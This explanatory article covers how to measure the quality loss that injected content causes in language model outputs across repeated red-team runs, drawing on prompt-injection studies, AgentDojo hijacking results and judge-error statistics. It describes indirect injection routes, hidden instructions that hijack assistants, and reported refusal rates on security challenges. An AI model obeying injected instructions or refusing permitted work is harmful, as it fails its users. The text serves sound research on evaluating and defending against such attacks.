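# Measuring how injected content degrades language model outputs across repeated red-team runs

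## Injected content, output quality and repeated runs

Injected content is text in a language model's input that the task does not need. Some of it is merely irrelevant, like the menu of a web page, and some comes from people who want to influence the output. Either kind may make the model's answers worse. Measuring how much worse is hard because the same model often gives different answers to the same input. A poor answer after an injection may be caused by the injection, or it may be one the model would occasionally have given anyway.

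### How outside text reaches a model

The user's message is only part of a language model's input. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, also list passages retrieved from a document store, results from web browsers and other tools, snippets of conversation, and traces of intermediate steps when the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions on its own. A system prompt, which contains the product operator's standing instructions, usually comes before all of this. Attackers sometimes alter the system prompt too, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026).

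The software joins these pieces into one long text, and nothing in the model's design firmly separates the parts it should obey from the parts it should only read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes current defences as attempts to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it.

An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the chat window. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, called this indirect prompt injection and described its routes: text on a public page that a search tool later fetches, an email to an assistant that reads the inbox, a comment in a shared code repository, or a snippet that the user copies and pastes without checking it. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google searched a store of 2 to 3 billion crawled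 pages a month and found injected text that included both pranks and malicious instructions. The malicious kind increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this relative increase doesn't show how common the pages are or whether any model obeyed them.

### Hijacking, quality loss and refusal

Injected content can cause three kinds of failure. In hijacking, the model carries out an instruction in the injected content. In quality loss, the model attempts the user's task but does it less well. In refusal, the model declines the task. Greshake and colleagues similarly distinguished malicious side tasks, corruption of the user's task, and attacks that make the service unavailable.

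Hijacking and quality loss can occur independently, so measuring one does not replace measuring the other. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two AI assistants a five-question algebra quiz whose PDF also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but readable by software. Both assistants solved the visible problems correctly and also solved the hidden one, so a grader who marked only the five visible answers would have missed the hijacking. An irrelevant sentence in a maths problem, by contrast, contains no instruction to follow, but the model may still get the answer wrong because of it.

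Refusals are hard to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports a web page that falsely claimed the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about it. A model that refuses because of this claim has done what the page's author wanted and failed its user. But a model might also refuse because it noticed something suspicious, which an operator could regard as the right behaviour. Both refusals score zero on the user's task, so researchers have to record refusals separately if they want to tell the two apart.

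### Two lines of research

Work on prompt injection began with demonstrations. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3 would abandon a translation task and print a taunt if the text to be translated told it to. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem the next day and traced it to developers appending a user's text to their own instructions. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied how simple handwritten inputs could divert the model from its goal or make it reveal its instructions, and noted that attackers could exploit GPT-3's randomness. All of this work was concerned with whether an attack could succeed, which a single success is enough to show.

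The other, older line of research measures how much irrelevant text harms performance. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence that did not contradict the correct answer to paragraphs from Wikipedia, then asked sixteen question-answering systems about them. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%, partly because the test kept the most damaging of several candidate sentences.

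Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant sentences to 100 school arithmetic problems. They wrote the sentences from templates, varying whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it named people connected with the problem's characters, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. They checked by hand that no sentence changed the right answer. An OpenAI model, asked to reason step by step, got 95% of the original problems right, but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered versions. Its accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it was about something else (80.7%).

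Shi and colleagues chose their 100 problems from those that at least one of the tested prompting methods had solved. That choice partly explains the high clean score and may account for some of the gap between clean and altered problems. The distractor lowered accuracy by nearly 23 points when each problem got a single answer, but by about 8 points, from 96% to 88.1%, when they took the majority answer from twenty solutions. The right answer appeared at least once among the twenty for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the model had mostly kept the ability to solve them, but the extra sentence made a correct solution less likely on any one attempt.

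These were 2022 models, and newer results are mixed. In the single-author working paper *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added a red herring to sixty graduate economics problems and found thirty-seven of thirty-eight models less accurate, by about 12 percentage points on average. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors resembling the question lower accuracy and make reasoning models write longer chains of reasoning. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), however, most of the open models stayed about as accurate on a short deduction when 32 irrelevant rules were added. Several were still perfect with 128 rules, although one fell to 65% with 64. These studies differ so much in their tasks and added text that their results don't really contradict one another, but they do rule out a single figure for the effect of irrelevant text.

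Added text can even help. Kukreja and colleagues measured the raw score that small open models give to a candidate next word. In their running example, placing a remark about computers before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score for "Berlin", while a sentence naming Paris as the capital of France raised it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found the same pattern with context from related and unrelated topics. A higher score for a word does not necessarily mean a better answer, but a measure of quality loss should still allow for negative values.

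The two lines now meet in studies that inject hostile text and then grade the user's task. Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat*, compared clean and injected versions of 500 prompts and averaged three repetitions. Their injections ranged from orders to abandon the task to a stray remark about a password, and one degradation index covered them all. That mixes hijacking with distraction, and a reader can't tell from the index which of the two a model suffered from. (The paper's abstract and results table also disagree about GPT-4, so it serves better as an example of the practice than as evidence about models.)

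### From finding examples to reporting rates

Red teaming means attacking a system to learn how it fails. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as traditionally a qualitative exercise in which testers looked for vulnerabilities and for attacks that exposed them. They write that it increasingly produces numbers, especially the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks judged successful. People then use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix worked.

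Measuring how often an attack works requires different evidence from finding a vulnerability. A red-teamer looking for a vulnerability can try a hundred things and report the one that worked, but anyone reporting a rate has to say what it is a rate of. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one attack succeeds 65% of the time in a test and another succeeds 40% of the time. These figures describe only the outputs collected. Calling the first attack better is a claim about attempts nobody has made yet, and to support it, the observed rates must serve as estimates of an underlying quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Their paper is about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with harmful requests, but the same reasoning applies to quality loss.

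### What quality loss is the average of

In one problem from Shi and colleagues, Claire will be 20 in two years, Jessica is six years older than Claire, and the model must find Jessica's current age, which is 24. This problem is one task. The original wording is the task's clean condition, and the version with an added sentence about the age of Claire's father is its injected condition. A run is one answer generated by the model to one task in one condition, so ten answers to each version make twenty runs of a single task.

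Now give each run a score $Y$, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (Whoever or whatever does the scoring can make mistakes, which is a separate problem.) The expected quality of a task in a condition, written $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, is the average score the model would reach over an unlimited number of runs. For $T$ tasks, the estimand is

$$\text{quality loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[Y_{t,\text{clean}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{t,\text{injected}}]\Big)$$

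A positive value means the injection makes answers worse. If the results are meant to apply to tasks beyond those tested, the average is defined over that wider population, and the tested tasks are a sample from it. The study also needs to define what counts as "injected" content, since the loss in quality from an on-topic sentence and the loss from an off-topic remark about shoe sizes are different quantities.

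Suppose the model solves the clean Jessica problem 90% of the time and the injected one 70% of the time, so the true loss on this task is 0.2. A tester who scores one clean and one injected answer as right (1) or wrong (0) can only observe a difference of 1, 0 or −1. If the runs are independent, the tester sees a drop (clean right, injected wrong) with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and an apparent improvement with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The most likely result, with probability 0.66, is no difference, even though the injection is harmful.

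A drop between one clean run and one injected run isn't much better as evidence. If the injection had no effect and the model solved both versions of the task 80% of the time, it would still solve the clean version and fail the injected one in 16% of pairs. The difference within a pair is an unbiased estimate of the injection's effect, but a single pair provides no way to estimate the error, and it covers only one task.

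Outputs often vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always picks its most likely next word. Akimitsu ran every version of every problem five times at this setting, and the final answer changed an average of 0.6 to 0.7 times over the five runs.

### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

The standard error is the typical amount by which estimates would vary if the whole study were repeated many times. For the invented Jessica numbers, it is about 55 percentage points with one run per condition and about 8 with fifty. Akimitsu estimates a loss of 12.3 points with a standard error of 2.7, which accounts for the fact that answers to the same problem, or from the same model, tend to be right or wrong together.

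The method for calculating a 95% confidence interval would give a range that contains the true value in 95% of such repetitions. The interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which for Akimitsu gives roughly 7 to 18 points.

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true loss were zero. People often misread it as the probability that the injection has no effect. Akimitsu's estimate lies more than four standard errors from zero, so its p-value is tiny and chance is an unlikely explanation of the 12-point loss. But a small p-value or a narrow interval doesn't rule out a biased comparison, and the figures don't show whether any 37 extra words (the median length of the red herring) would have caused the same loss.

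A large p-value doesn't show that an effect is absent. Akimitsu also tested whether asking for an explanation changed the damage and found 1.4 points more damage, with a standard error of 1.3, which the paper correctly calls indistinguishable from zero. The confidence interval runs from about 4 points more damage to about 1 point less, so a modest harm from asking for explanations is quite possible.

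Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, where "detect" usually means getting a p-value below 0.05. A study with a standard error of 2.7 points has an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of about 7.6 points, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a true loss of 3 points. Akimitsu's analysis has this standard error even with 45,402 scored answers, because all those answers come from sixty problems and thirty-eight models.

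## Scoring the loss of quality

The formula for quality loss doesn't account for scoring errors, which all judges make, whether they are programs, people or other models. If a judge errs equally often on clean and injected outputs, the measured loss is usually too small. If it errs more often on one than the other, the scores can show a loss when there is none or hide a real one.

### Ways to score an output

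When a task has a single right answer, a program can extract the final answer from the output and compare it with a stored solution. This takes little compute, and no instruction hidden in the output can change the verdict, but the extraction is a weak point. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, includes a manual audit of 46 maths problems that the original model got right and the retrained model apparently got wrong. In 12 of them, the new answer was correct, but the scoring program failed to extract it or rejected its format. Another 10 answers were unfinished, 20 ended with the answer to an unrelated problem, and only 4 contained a real reasoning error. The audit compares two models, not clean and injected inputs, and it covers only problems where the score got worse. Still, an injection that only changed how a model formats its answers would produce the same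 kind of false loss.

For code, the equivalent is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the generated code on chosen inputs and check the results. Tests check only what their writer thought of, so code that also copies a password file to a stranger can pass every test.

A text can be summarized or translated well in many different wordings. Ganiuly and Smaiyl scored summaries and translations with ROUGE-L and BLEU, which measure the overlap in wording between an output and a reference text. They scored questions by exact answers and code by unit tests. A five-point drop in word overlap and a five-point drop in correct answers are different amounts of harm, so an average over all these tasks has no clear unit. Ganiuly and Smaiyl also measured how similar each injected output was to the clean one, which counts every change as damage, including improvements and ordinary variation between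 runs.

The paper's final resilience score is a weighted average of three components, which for GPT-4 are 0.883, 0.932 and 0.884. GPT-4's published score is 0.871. A weighted average with positive weights can't be lower than its lowest component, yet the published score is lower for all four models tested. Readers need the component scores to detect this discrepancy.

For open-ended work such as advice or an essay, graders often use a rubric, a written description of what earns each grade. Converting the grades to pass or fail loses information, because the pass rate stays the same when an injection turns excellent answers into adequate ones that still pass. Model judges are popular because they can apply a rubric to thousands of outputs, but their errors are harder to predict than those of a program that compares numbers.

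Injected content can make an answer more expensive to produce while leaving it correct. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) found that it could lengthen the reasoning some models generate before answering, by 13-fold on one set of factual questions and 46-fold on another. The models still gave answers that fitted the question, so a correctness score would show no loss. Providers often hide this reasoning from users, so the only visible signs may be a longer wait and, for whoever pays for the model, a larger bill. To detect this harm, a study has to record length or cost separately.

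### What AgentDojo measures

An agent's work often ends in an action, such as sending an email or paying a bill, so the text of its answer isn't enough to score it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test bed with four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack chat system, a travel agency and a bank. It had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a smaller set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting gave 629 cases. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such a case a hijacking scenario.

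After each run, fixed programs inspect the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model judges because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

They report three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task despite the injection. The targeted attack success rate, which measures hijacking, is the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal. Subtracting utility under attack from benign utility gives the quality loss. These are some of the 2024 results from Debenedetti and colleagues, with the subtraction added:

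| Model | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Loss (points) | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 27.0 | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 18.9 | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 16.2 | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | −0.8 | 8.4% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 0.3 | 1.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out the attacker's goal less often than GPT-4o but lost more of its usefulness, so which model ranks higher depends on whether hijacking or quality loss is measured. Command-R+ looks robust on both measures, but it completed only a quarter of the tasks to begin with. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has diverted them.

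An agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's, for example by paying the user's bill and then paying the attacker. The paper's definition of utility under attack excludes runs with adversarial side effects, but judging from its numbers, the checks don't seem to fully enforce this. One of its tables gives GPT-4o a utility of 50.1% and a hijacking rate of 57.7%, though others give a hijacking rate of 47.7% for what seems to be the same attack. If the higher rate is right, the two figures add up to 107.8%, so at least 7.8% of cases must count toward both measures. *SecOPD* describes the measures as not mutually exclusive.

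The paper also uses the term "untargeted attack success rate" for the share of cases in which the agent fails the user's task. This rate includes failures that the injection didn't cause. GPT-4o failed 31% of the tasks with no injection, and between 31% and 33% with three weaker injections. The loss was between 0.5 and 2.2 points, which is within sampling error.

Subtracting utility under attack from clean utility makes sense only if both averages cover the same tasks in the same proportions. *Render Before Reading* (2026) removes the injections but runs the same list of task and attacker-goal pairs, so a task that appears with nine attacker goals counts nine times in both averages. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead uses 21 clean cases and 390 attacked ones, and one of its trained models scores 52.4% clean and 66.9% under attack. The injections may have helped, but the gap could also come from the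 small clean set, where each case is worth almost five points, or from uneven weighting, since 390 isn't a multiple of 21 and the tasks therefore can't all have equal weight under attack.

A model's score can also change between versions of the test bed even if its behaviour doesn't, because the mix of settings has changed. In version 1.2.1, 560 of the 949 pairs come from the office workspace, whose share of the overall average has risen from 38% to 59%.

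Fixed checks can also be wrong. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found AgentDojo tasks in which the injection overwrote text that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill. No agent could complete those tasks, even if it ignored the attacker. A Slack check required exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox, so an agent that sent the right summary and then a second message failed. After the researchers moved the injections and repaired the checks, GPT-4o's utility under one attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

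Bhagwatkar and colleagues found worse problems in another test bed, Agent Security Bench. It scores the user's task as zero whenever the agent calls an attacker's tool, even if the agent also completed the task, so its quality score partly duplicates its hijacking score. It also forces attacker tools into the set the agent has chosen and counts their use as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

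Hijacking rates depend on how strictly the check defines success. AgentDojo's check counts a hijacking only if the model completes the attacker's whole goal with the right details. One goal in the travel setting involved both booking an expensive hotel and emailing out the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but its hijacking rate for that goal was 0%.

Hijacking rates for newer models vary with where the injection appears. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen models on AgentDojo and found an average hijacking rate of 37.5% when the injection was in a tool's output. When they moved the same text into the tool's description, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 8.8% to 74.6%. These figures measure only hijacking, and quality loss could follow a different pattern.

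### Refusals and invalid outputs

Suppose 80 of 100 clean runs are good. With injected content, the model refuses in 30 of 100 runs, and 56 of the other 70 are good. Quality among answered runs is still 80%, which suggests no loss. Across all 100 runs it is 56%, a loss of 24 points. This overall figure equals the answered share multiplied by the quality of the answers (0.7 × 0.8), and it describes what users received because it includes the refusals.

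The answered-only figure can also mislead because the model may refuse some tasks more often than others. Suppose 50 of 100 clean runs are on easy tasks, which the model always gets right, and 50 are on hard tasks, which it gets right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is again 80%. If the injection causes 30 refusals, all on hard tasks, and changes nothing else, the model answers 50 easy runs and 20 hard ones and gets 62 of the 70 right, or 89%. The answered-only figure rises by nine points even though the injection has only done harm.

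Refusals can largely determine a model's score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models on computer security challenges without injections. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of its runs and scored 9.4%. Those figures add up to 100%, so it apparently solved every challenge it agreed to attempt. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and scored 0%, which the paper attributes to a policy filter and not to a lack of ability. Quality among answered runs is therefore undefined for Fable 5.

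An agent can also fail to act without openly refusing. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hijacking rate of zero under its default instructions. The researchers inspected its runs and found that it had often put off financial actions because the request lacked some detail. They told the agent that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification, so that they would be less likely to mistake inaction for resistance to the attack.

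Some outputs are empty, cut off, or impossible for the scoring program to read. Researchers can't simply delete these, because injected content may have caused them. A long injection uses up part of the space available to the model, and a model that reasons at great length may reach its limit before it answers. Such runs should score zero, like any other run that leaves the user with nothing. If a run fails because of a network problem unrelated to the content, the researcher can repeat it, provided the same rule applies in every condition. The limits should also match. In the AgentDojo tests in *SecOPD*, the newly trained models had room for 32,768 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but the original model had only 16,384.

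### How judge errors change the measured loss

A judge that marks outputs as good or bad can go wrong in two ways. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly good outputs that it marks as good, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly bad outputs that it marks as good. Chouldechova and colleagues use these rates to show how judge error distorts attack success rates, and the same algebra applies to quality. If the true rate of good outputs is $q$, the judge will on average report

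$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR}\times q + \text{FPR}\times(1-q)$$

The first term is the good outputs that the judge recognises, and the second is the bad ones that it lets through. If both error rates are the same in the clean and injected conditions, subtracting the injected rate from the clean one gives

$$\text{observed loss} = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times\text{true loss}$$

If a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and the true rate of good outputs falls from 80% to 68%, the judge will score 74% of clean outputs and 64.4% of injected ones as good. Its scores then show a loss of 9.6 points, when the true loss is 12. A judge no better than chance has equal TPR and FPR, so its scores would show no loss however much the injection lowered quality.

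A judge whose errors differ between conditions can create a false loss of quality. Suppose 80% of answers are good in both conditions, so the injection does no harm, and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers in both. It recognises 95% of the good answers in clean runs but only 85% in injected runs, perhaps because those answers mention the injected topic in passing. The measured rate is then 78% for clean runs and 70% for injected ones, and the judge's errors account for the whole 8-point loss. More runs would narrow the confidence interval around this false loss, making it look more certain.

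Judge error can also hide a real loss. If the true rate falls from 80% to 70%, but the judge's FPR rises from 0.1 to about 0.37 on injected outputs while its TPR stays at 0.9, the measured rate is 74% in both conditions.

Checking the judge's overall accuracy doesn't rule out any of this. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two systems, both with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge's measured rates average 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because its errors are mostly missed successes on the first and mostly false alarms on the second. They also cite a real case in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook a harmless pattern in Claude 2.1's responses for harmful answers, an error they rarely made with other models.

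Ganiuly and Smaiyl rechecked the scores of 100 random samples by hand, and over 93% agreed with human judgement. But only a fifth of their inputs were clean, so the sample would have contained about 20 clean outputs, too few to tell whether the scoring worked equally well on clean and injected text.

### Reliability of model judges in adversarial tests

The largest recent check, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), concerns judges of harmfulness. It used several attack methods to put 100 harmful requests to four open models, and collected 6,642 human labels of the outputs. Labellers saw the output and the original request, without the attack's alterations, and graded the output from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

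Four model judges then scored a subset of 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of them did little better. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs to unaltered harmful requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Changing the cut-off score didn't solve the problem. For JailJudge, another of the judges, the probability of ranking a harmful output above a harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

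These figures are alarming, but people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are common and easy to classify, so accuracy over all outputs would probably be higher. For the same reason, these error rates can't be put straight into the formula for a full set of runs. Judging whether an answer is harmful is also a different task from judging whether a summary is good. But the judges' accuracy changed with the attack and with the model under test, and that finding does carry over to quality loss, because this kind of error produces false differences.

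The researchers also multiplied reported attack success rates by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that were harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this correction. That attack tries many variations of each request, and each variation is another chance for a false alarm. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back successes the judge missed, so the correction is only partial.

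Adding judges helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had five models from five companies review every apparent success and counted it only if at least four agreed. If each judge wrongly flagged 20% of harmless outputs, and their errors were independent, at least four would flag the same harmless output less than 1% of the time. But if they all made the same mistakes, the panel would still flag 20%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A panel that reviews only apparent successes also can't recover successes that the first judge missed.

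### Reducing and correcting judge error

The quality judge should receive the user's task, the output and any reference answer, but not the injected text or the name of the condition. Otherwise, a human judge may expect injected outputs to be worse, and a model judge may follow the injection. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attackers can still manipulate model judges, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on the model and on the wording of its instructions. Even when the injected text is hidden, an output may reveal it by quoting it or obviously obeying it. A judge who can't see the injected instruction may also fail to recognise hijacking, so hijacking needs a separate check.

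Validation should use human labels from each condition, including outputs that the judge marked as bad as well as those it marked as good. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, and the same reasoning applies to clean and injected runs. Researchers can then turn the formula round to estimate the true rate in each condition:

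$$\hat q = \frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

In the example of the false 8-point loss, the clean estimate is (0.78 − 0.1) / 0.85 and the injected one is (0.70 − 0.1) / 0.75. Both equal 80%, so the loss disappears. Using the average error rates for both conditions would have increased the apparent loss to 10 points.

The correction also enlarges random error, because it divides by TPR − FPR, which is less than 1. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the standard error grows by a quarter. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.5, it grows tenfold, so the results from such a poor judge are hardly worth correcting.

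The error rates are estimated from a limited number of labels, so the confidence interval for the corrected loss has to account for that uncertainty. The bootstrap is one way to do this. The researcher draws tasks and hand-labelled outputs at random from those collected, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rates and the corrected loss. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the corrected losses gives the 95% confidence interval.

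Suppose the judge in the false-loss example had been validated on 100 good and 100 bad outputs in each condition, 400 human labels in all. Uncertainty about its error rates alone would give the corrected loss a standard error of about 4.5 points. Even with unlimited runs, the estimated loss would be zero with a 95% interval of roughly 9 points either side. Narrowing that interval would require more human labels or a better judge.

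## Choosing what the injected runs are compared with

Suppose 80% of a model's clean outputs are good but only 68% of its injected ones are, and the judge makes no mistakes. The 12-point loss is real, but the injection's content may have caused it, or the model may do worse whenever its input gets longer or changes at all. Akimitsu's red herring left the same doubt about the cause. Separating these explanations takes more conditions than clean and injected.

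### What each comparison isolates

Four conditions per task are enough for most purposes. The scores in this table are invented.

| Condition | What the model receives | Good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The original task | 80% |
| Paraphrase | The same task in slightly different words | 79% |
| Control text | The original task plus harmless text of the injection's length, in the same position | 76% |
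| Injected | The original task plus the injection | 68% |

If $q$ is the rate of good outputs in a condition, the quality loss splits into two parts:

$$q_{\text{clean}}-q_{\text{injected}}=(q_{\text{clean}}-q_{\text{control}})+(q_{\text{control}}-q_{\text{injected}})$$

Of the 12-point drop, 4 points come from adding harmless text of that length in that position, and the other 8 come from the content of this injection.

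The paraphrase shows how far the score moves when the task's wording changes in a way that shouldn't matter. If paraphrases typically moved the score by 5 points in either direction, a 4-point effect of added text would be within the range that rewording alone produces. The paraphrase isn't part of the sum, because an injection doesn't change the task's wording.

If the researcher runs each clean prompt more than once, the clean condition also shows how much scores vary by chance. Two batches of clean runs have the same expected score, so any gap between them is due to chance. This comparison is essential when a study measures the flip rate, the share of answers that change. If a model solves a task 80% of the time, two independent clean runs will disagree (one right, one wrong) about 32% of the time. If an injection lowers the success rate to 70%, a clean run and an injected run will disagree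 38% of the time. Most of that 38% is due to chance, so reporting that the injection "changed 38% of answers" would overstate its effect.

Which loss to report depends on the claim. The 12-point loss between clean and injected runs is the right measure of harm, because users experience all of it whatever the cause. Supporting a claim that the injection's wording causes the loss requires the 8-point figure.

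### Matching the control text

The control text should go exactly where the injection goes. If the injection is in an email that an agent reads, the control text should be at the same point in the same email. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faulty AgentDojo tasks in which the injection overwrote information. A control text in the same place would have overwritten the same information, and the equally poor scores in the control runs would have exposed the problem.

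The effect of added text can depend heavily on where it appears in the prompt. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave models an image, a yes-or-no question about it and an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. In one set of tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, the sentence changed 3.7% of answers when it came before the question and 16.5% when it came after. If a researcher put the control text before the question and the injection after it, much of the difference in their effects could come from position.

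The words that introduce the added text need to match too. In those tests, the line "The following caption is possibly related to the image:" came before the sentence. When the researchers put that line after the question and left the sentence out, 13.5% of answers still changed. Accuracy was about 86% on the clean questions, 80.8% with the introductory line alone, and 78.2% with the line and the sentence. So about two-thirds of the loss came from the introduction. (The paper's main results give this model a flip rate of only 2.3% on the same benchmark, with what seems to be the same kind of added text. The tests are therefore better for comparing variants than for estimating the size of the effect.)

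The main experiment of Wang and colleagues used three conditions: no added text, an irrelevant sentence with no claim of relevance, and an irrelevant sentence with the "possibly related" line. On a benchmark called MME, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 87.6% with no added text, 87.8% with the plain sentence and 60.1% with the framed one, when it answered "no" to almost everything. Without the plain-sentence condition, researchers would have attributed the drop to irrelevant text alone, when it depended on the claim of relevance. Results differed for the other three models. On MME, framing lowered LLaVA's score by about a point, while the smaller Qwen model's score fell by more than ten points even with the plain sentence.

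One control sentence is not enough, because it may happen to improve or worsen the model's output. It is safer to draw many control texts at random from a pool, after checking that none of them answers or contradicts the task.

A plain sentence differs from an injected instruction in two ways, since it is neither hostile nor an instruction. A fifth condition containing a harmless instruction, such as a request to use short sentences, would help separate the effect of hostile content from the effect of adding any instruction.

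### Mixing the order of the runs

Most tests send their prompts to a commercial service, and the provider can change the model, its settings or its filters without changing the product's name. Suppose such a change lowers quality by 5 points at noon. If the researcher does all the clean runs in the morning and all the injected runs in the afternoon, a harmless injection will appear to have caused the drop.

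To interleave the runs, the researcher divides the work into blocks, each containing one run of every condition for a given task, and shuffles the order within each block. One block might run the control text, clean, injected and paraphrase versions in that order, and the next might start with the injected version. Ten blocks give forty runs per task. A change at noon then affects all the conditions about equally and largely cancels out when they are compared. Without shuffling, the injected run might always come last, when the tester is closest to a usage limit.

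Even with interleaving, if the service got worse halfway through, the result is an average over two versions of it, and the injection may have affected them differently. Recording the time and reported model version of every run makes it possible to check for this.

Each run should also start from a fresh conversation, because text from an injected run could otherwise remain in the model's input during the next clean run. An agent's simulated accounts need resetting for the same reason. A model judge is often a commercial service too, so it should receive the injected and clean outputs in mixed order.

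### How often harmless edits change answers

A control can change what a result appears to show. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out those where the patient's gender was medically relevant. They swapped the gender words in each question and gave both versions to an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Its answer changed on 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, altering about as many tokens, its answer changed on 14.1%. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

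For a 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 7.4% for gender and 6.0% for paraphrase. Only this 1.4-point difference was statistically significant, but the smaller model's difference was close to it, at 0.8 points. The smaller model's p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly 2 points below zero to 3 points above it, so a small gender effect in both models fits the data. Treating the whole 14.9% as the effect of gender would still greatly overstate that effect.

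Yang and colleagues explain the problem using causal inference. An experimenter can change a patient's gender in a prompt only by changing words, which also alters the grammar and word frequencies. Every edit is therefore a compound treatment that combines the intended change with the particular text used to make it. Replacing pronouns might have a different effect from stating the patient's gender outright, so "the effect of gender" has no single value until someone specifies the wording. Prompt edits often violate treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect.

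The same argument applies to injected content. An injection has a topic, tone, length and position, and perhaps an instruction, and any of these might lower output quality. Researchers can define the injection so narrowly that its versions hardly differ, vary its wording and check that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect over many versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of the last approach, testing whether the edit changes the output more, on average, than a harmless rewording of similar size.

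They applied the test to MedPerturb, a 2025 study which reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. It used 100 patient descriptions, and for each one the model decided whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed tests or a referral. The edits swapped the gender words, removed them, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language. With two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change, this made 120 tests. After they corrected for the number of tests, only 5 were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. They could not distinguish the effect of either gender edit from that of paraphrasing.

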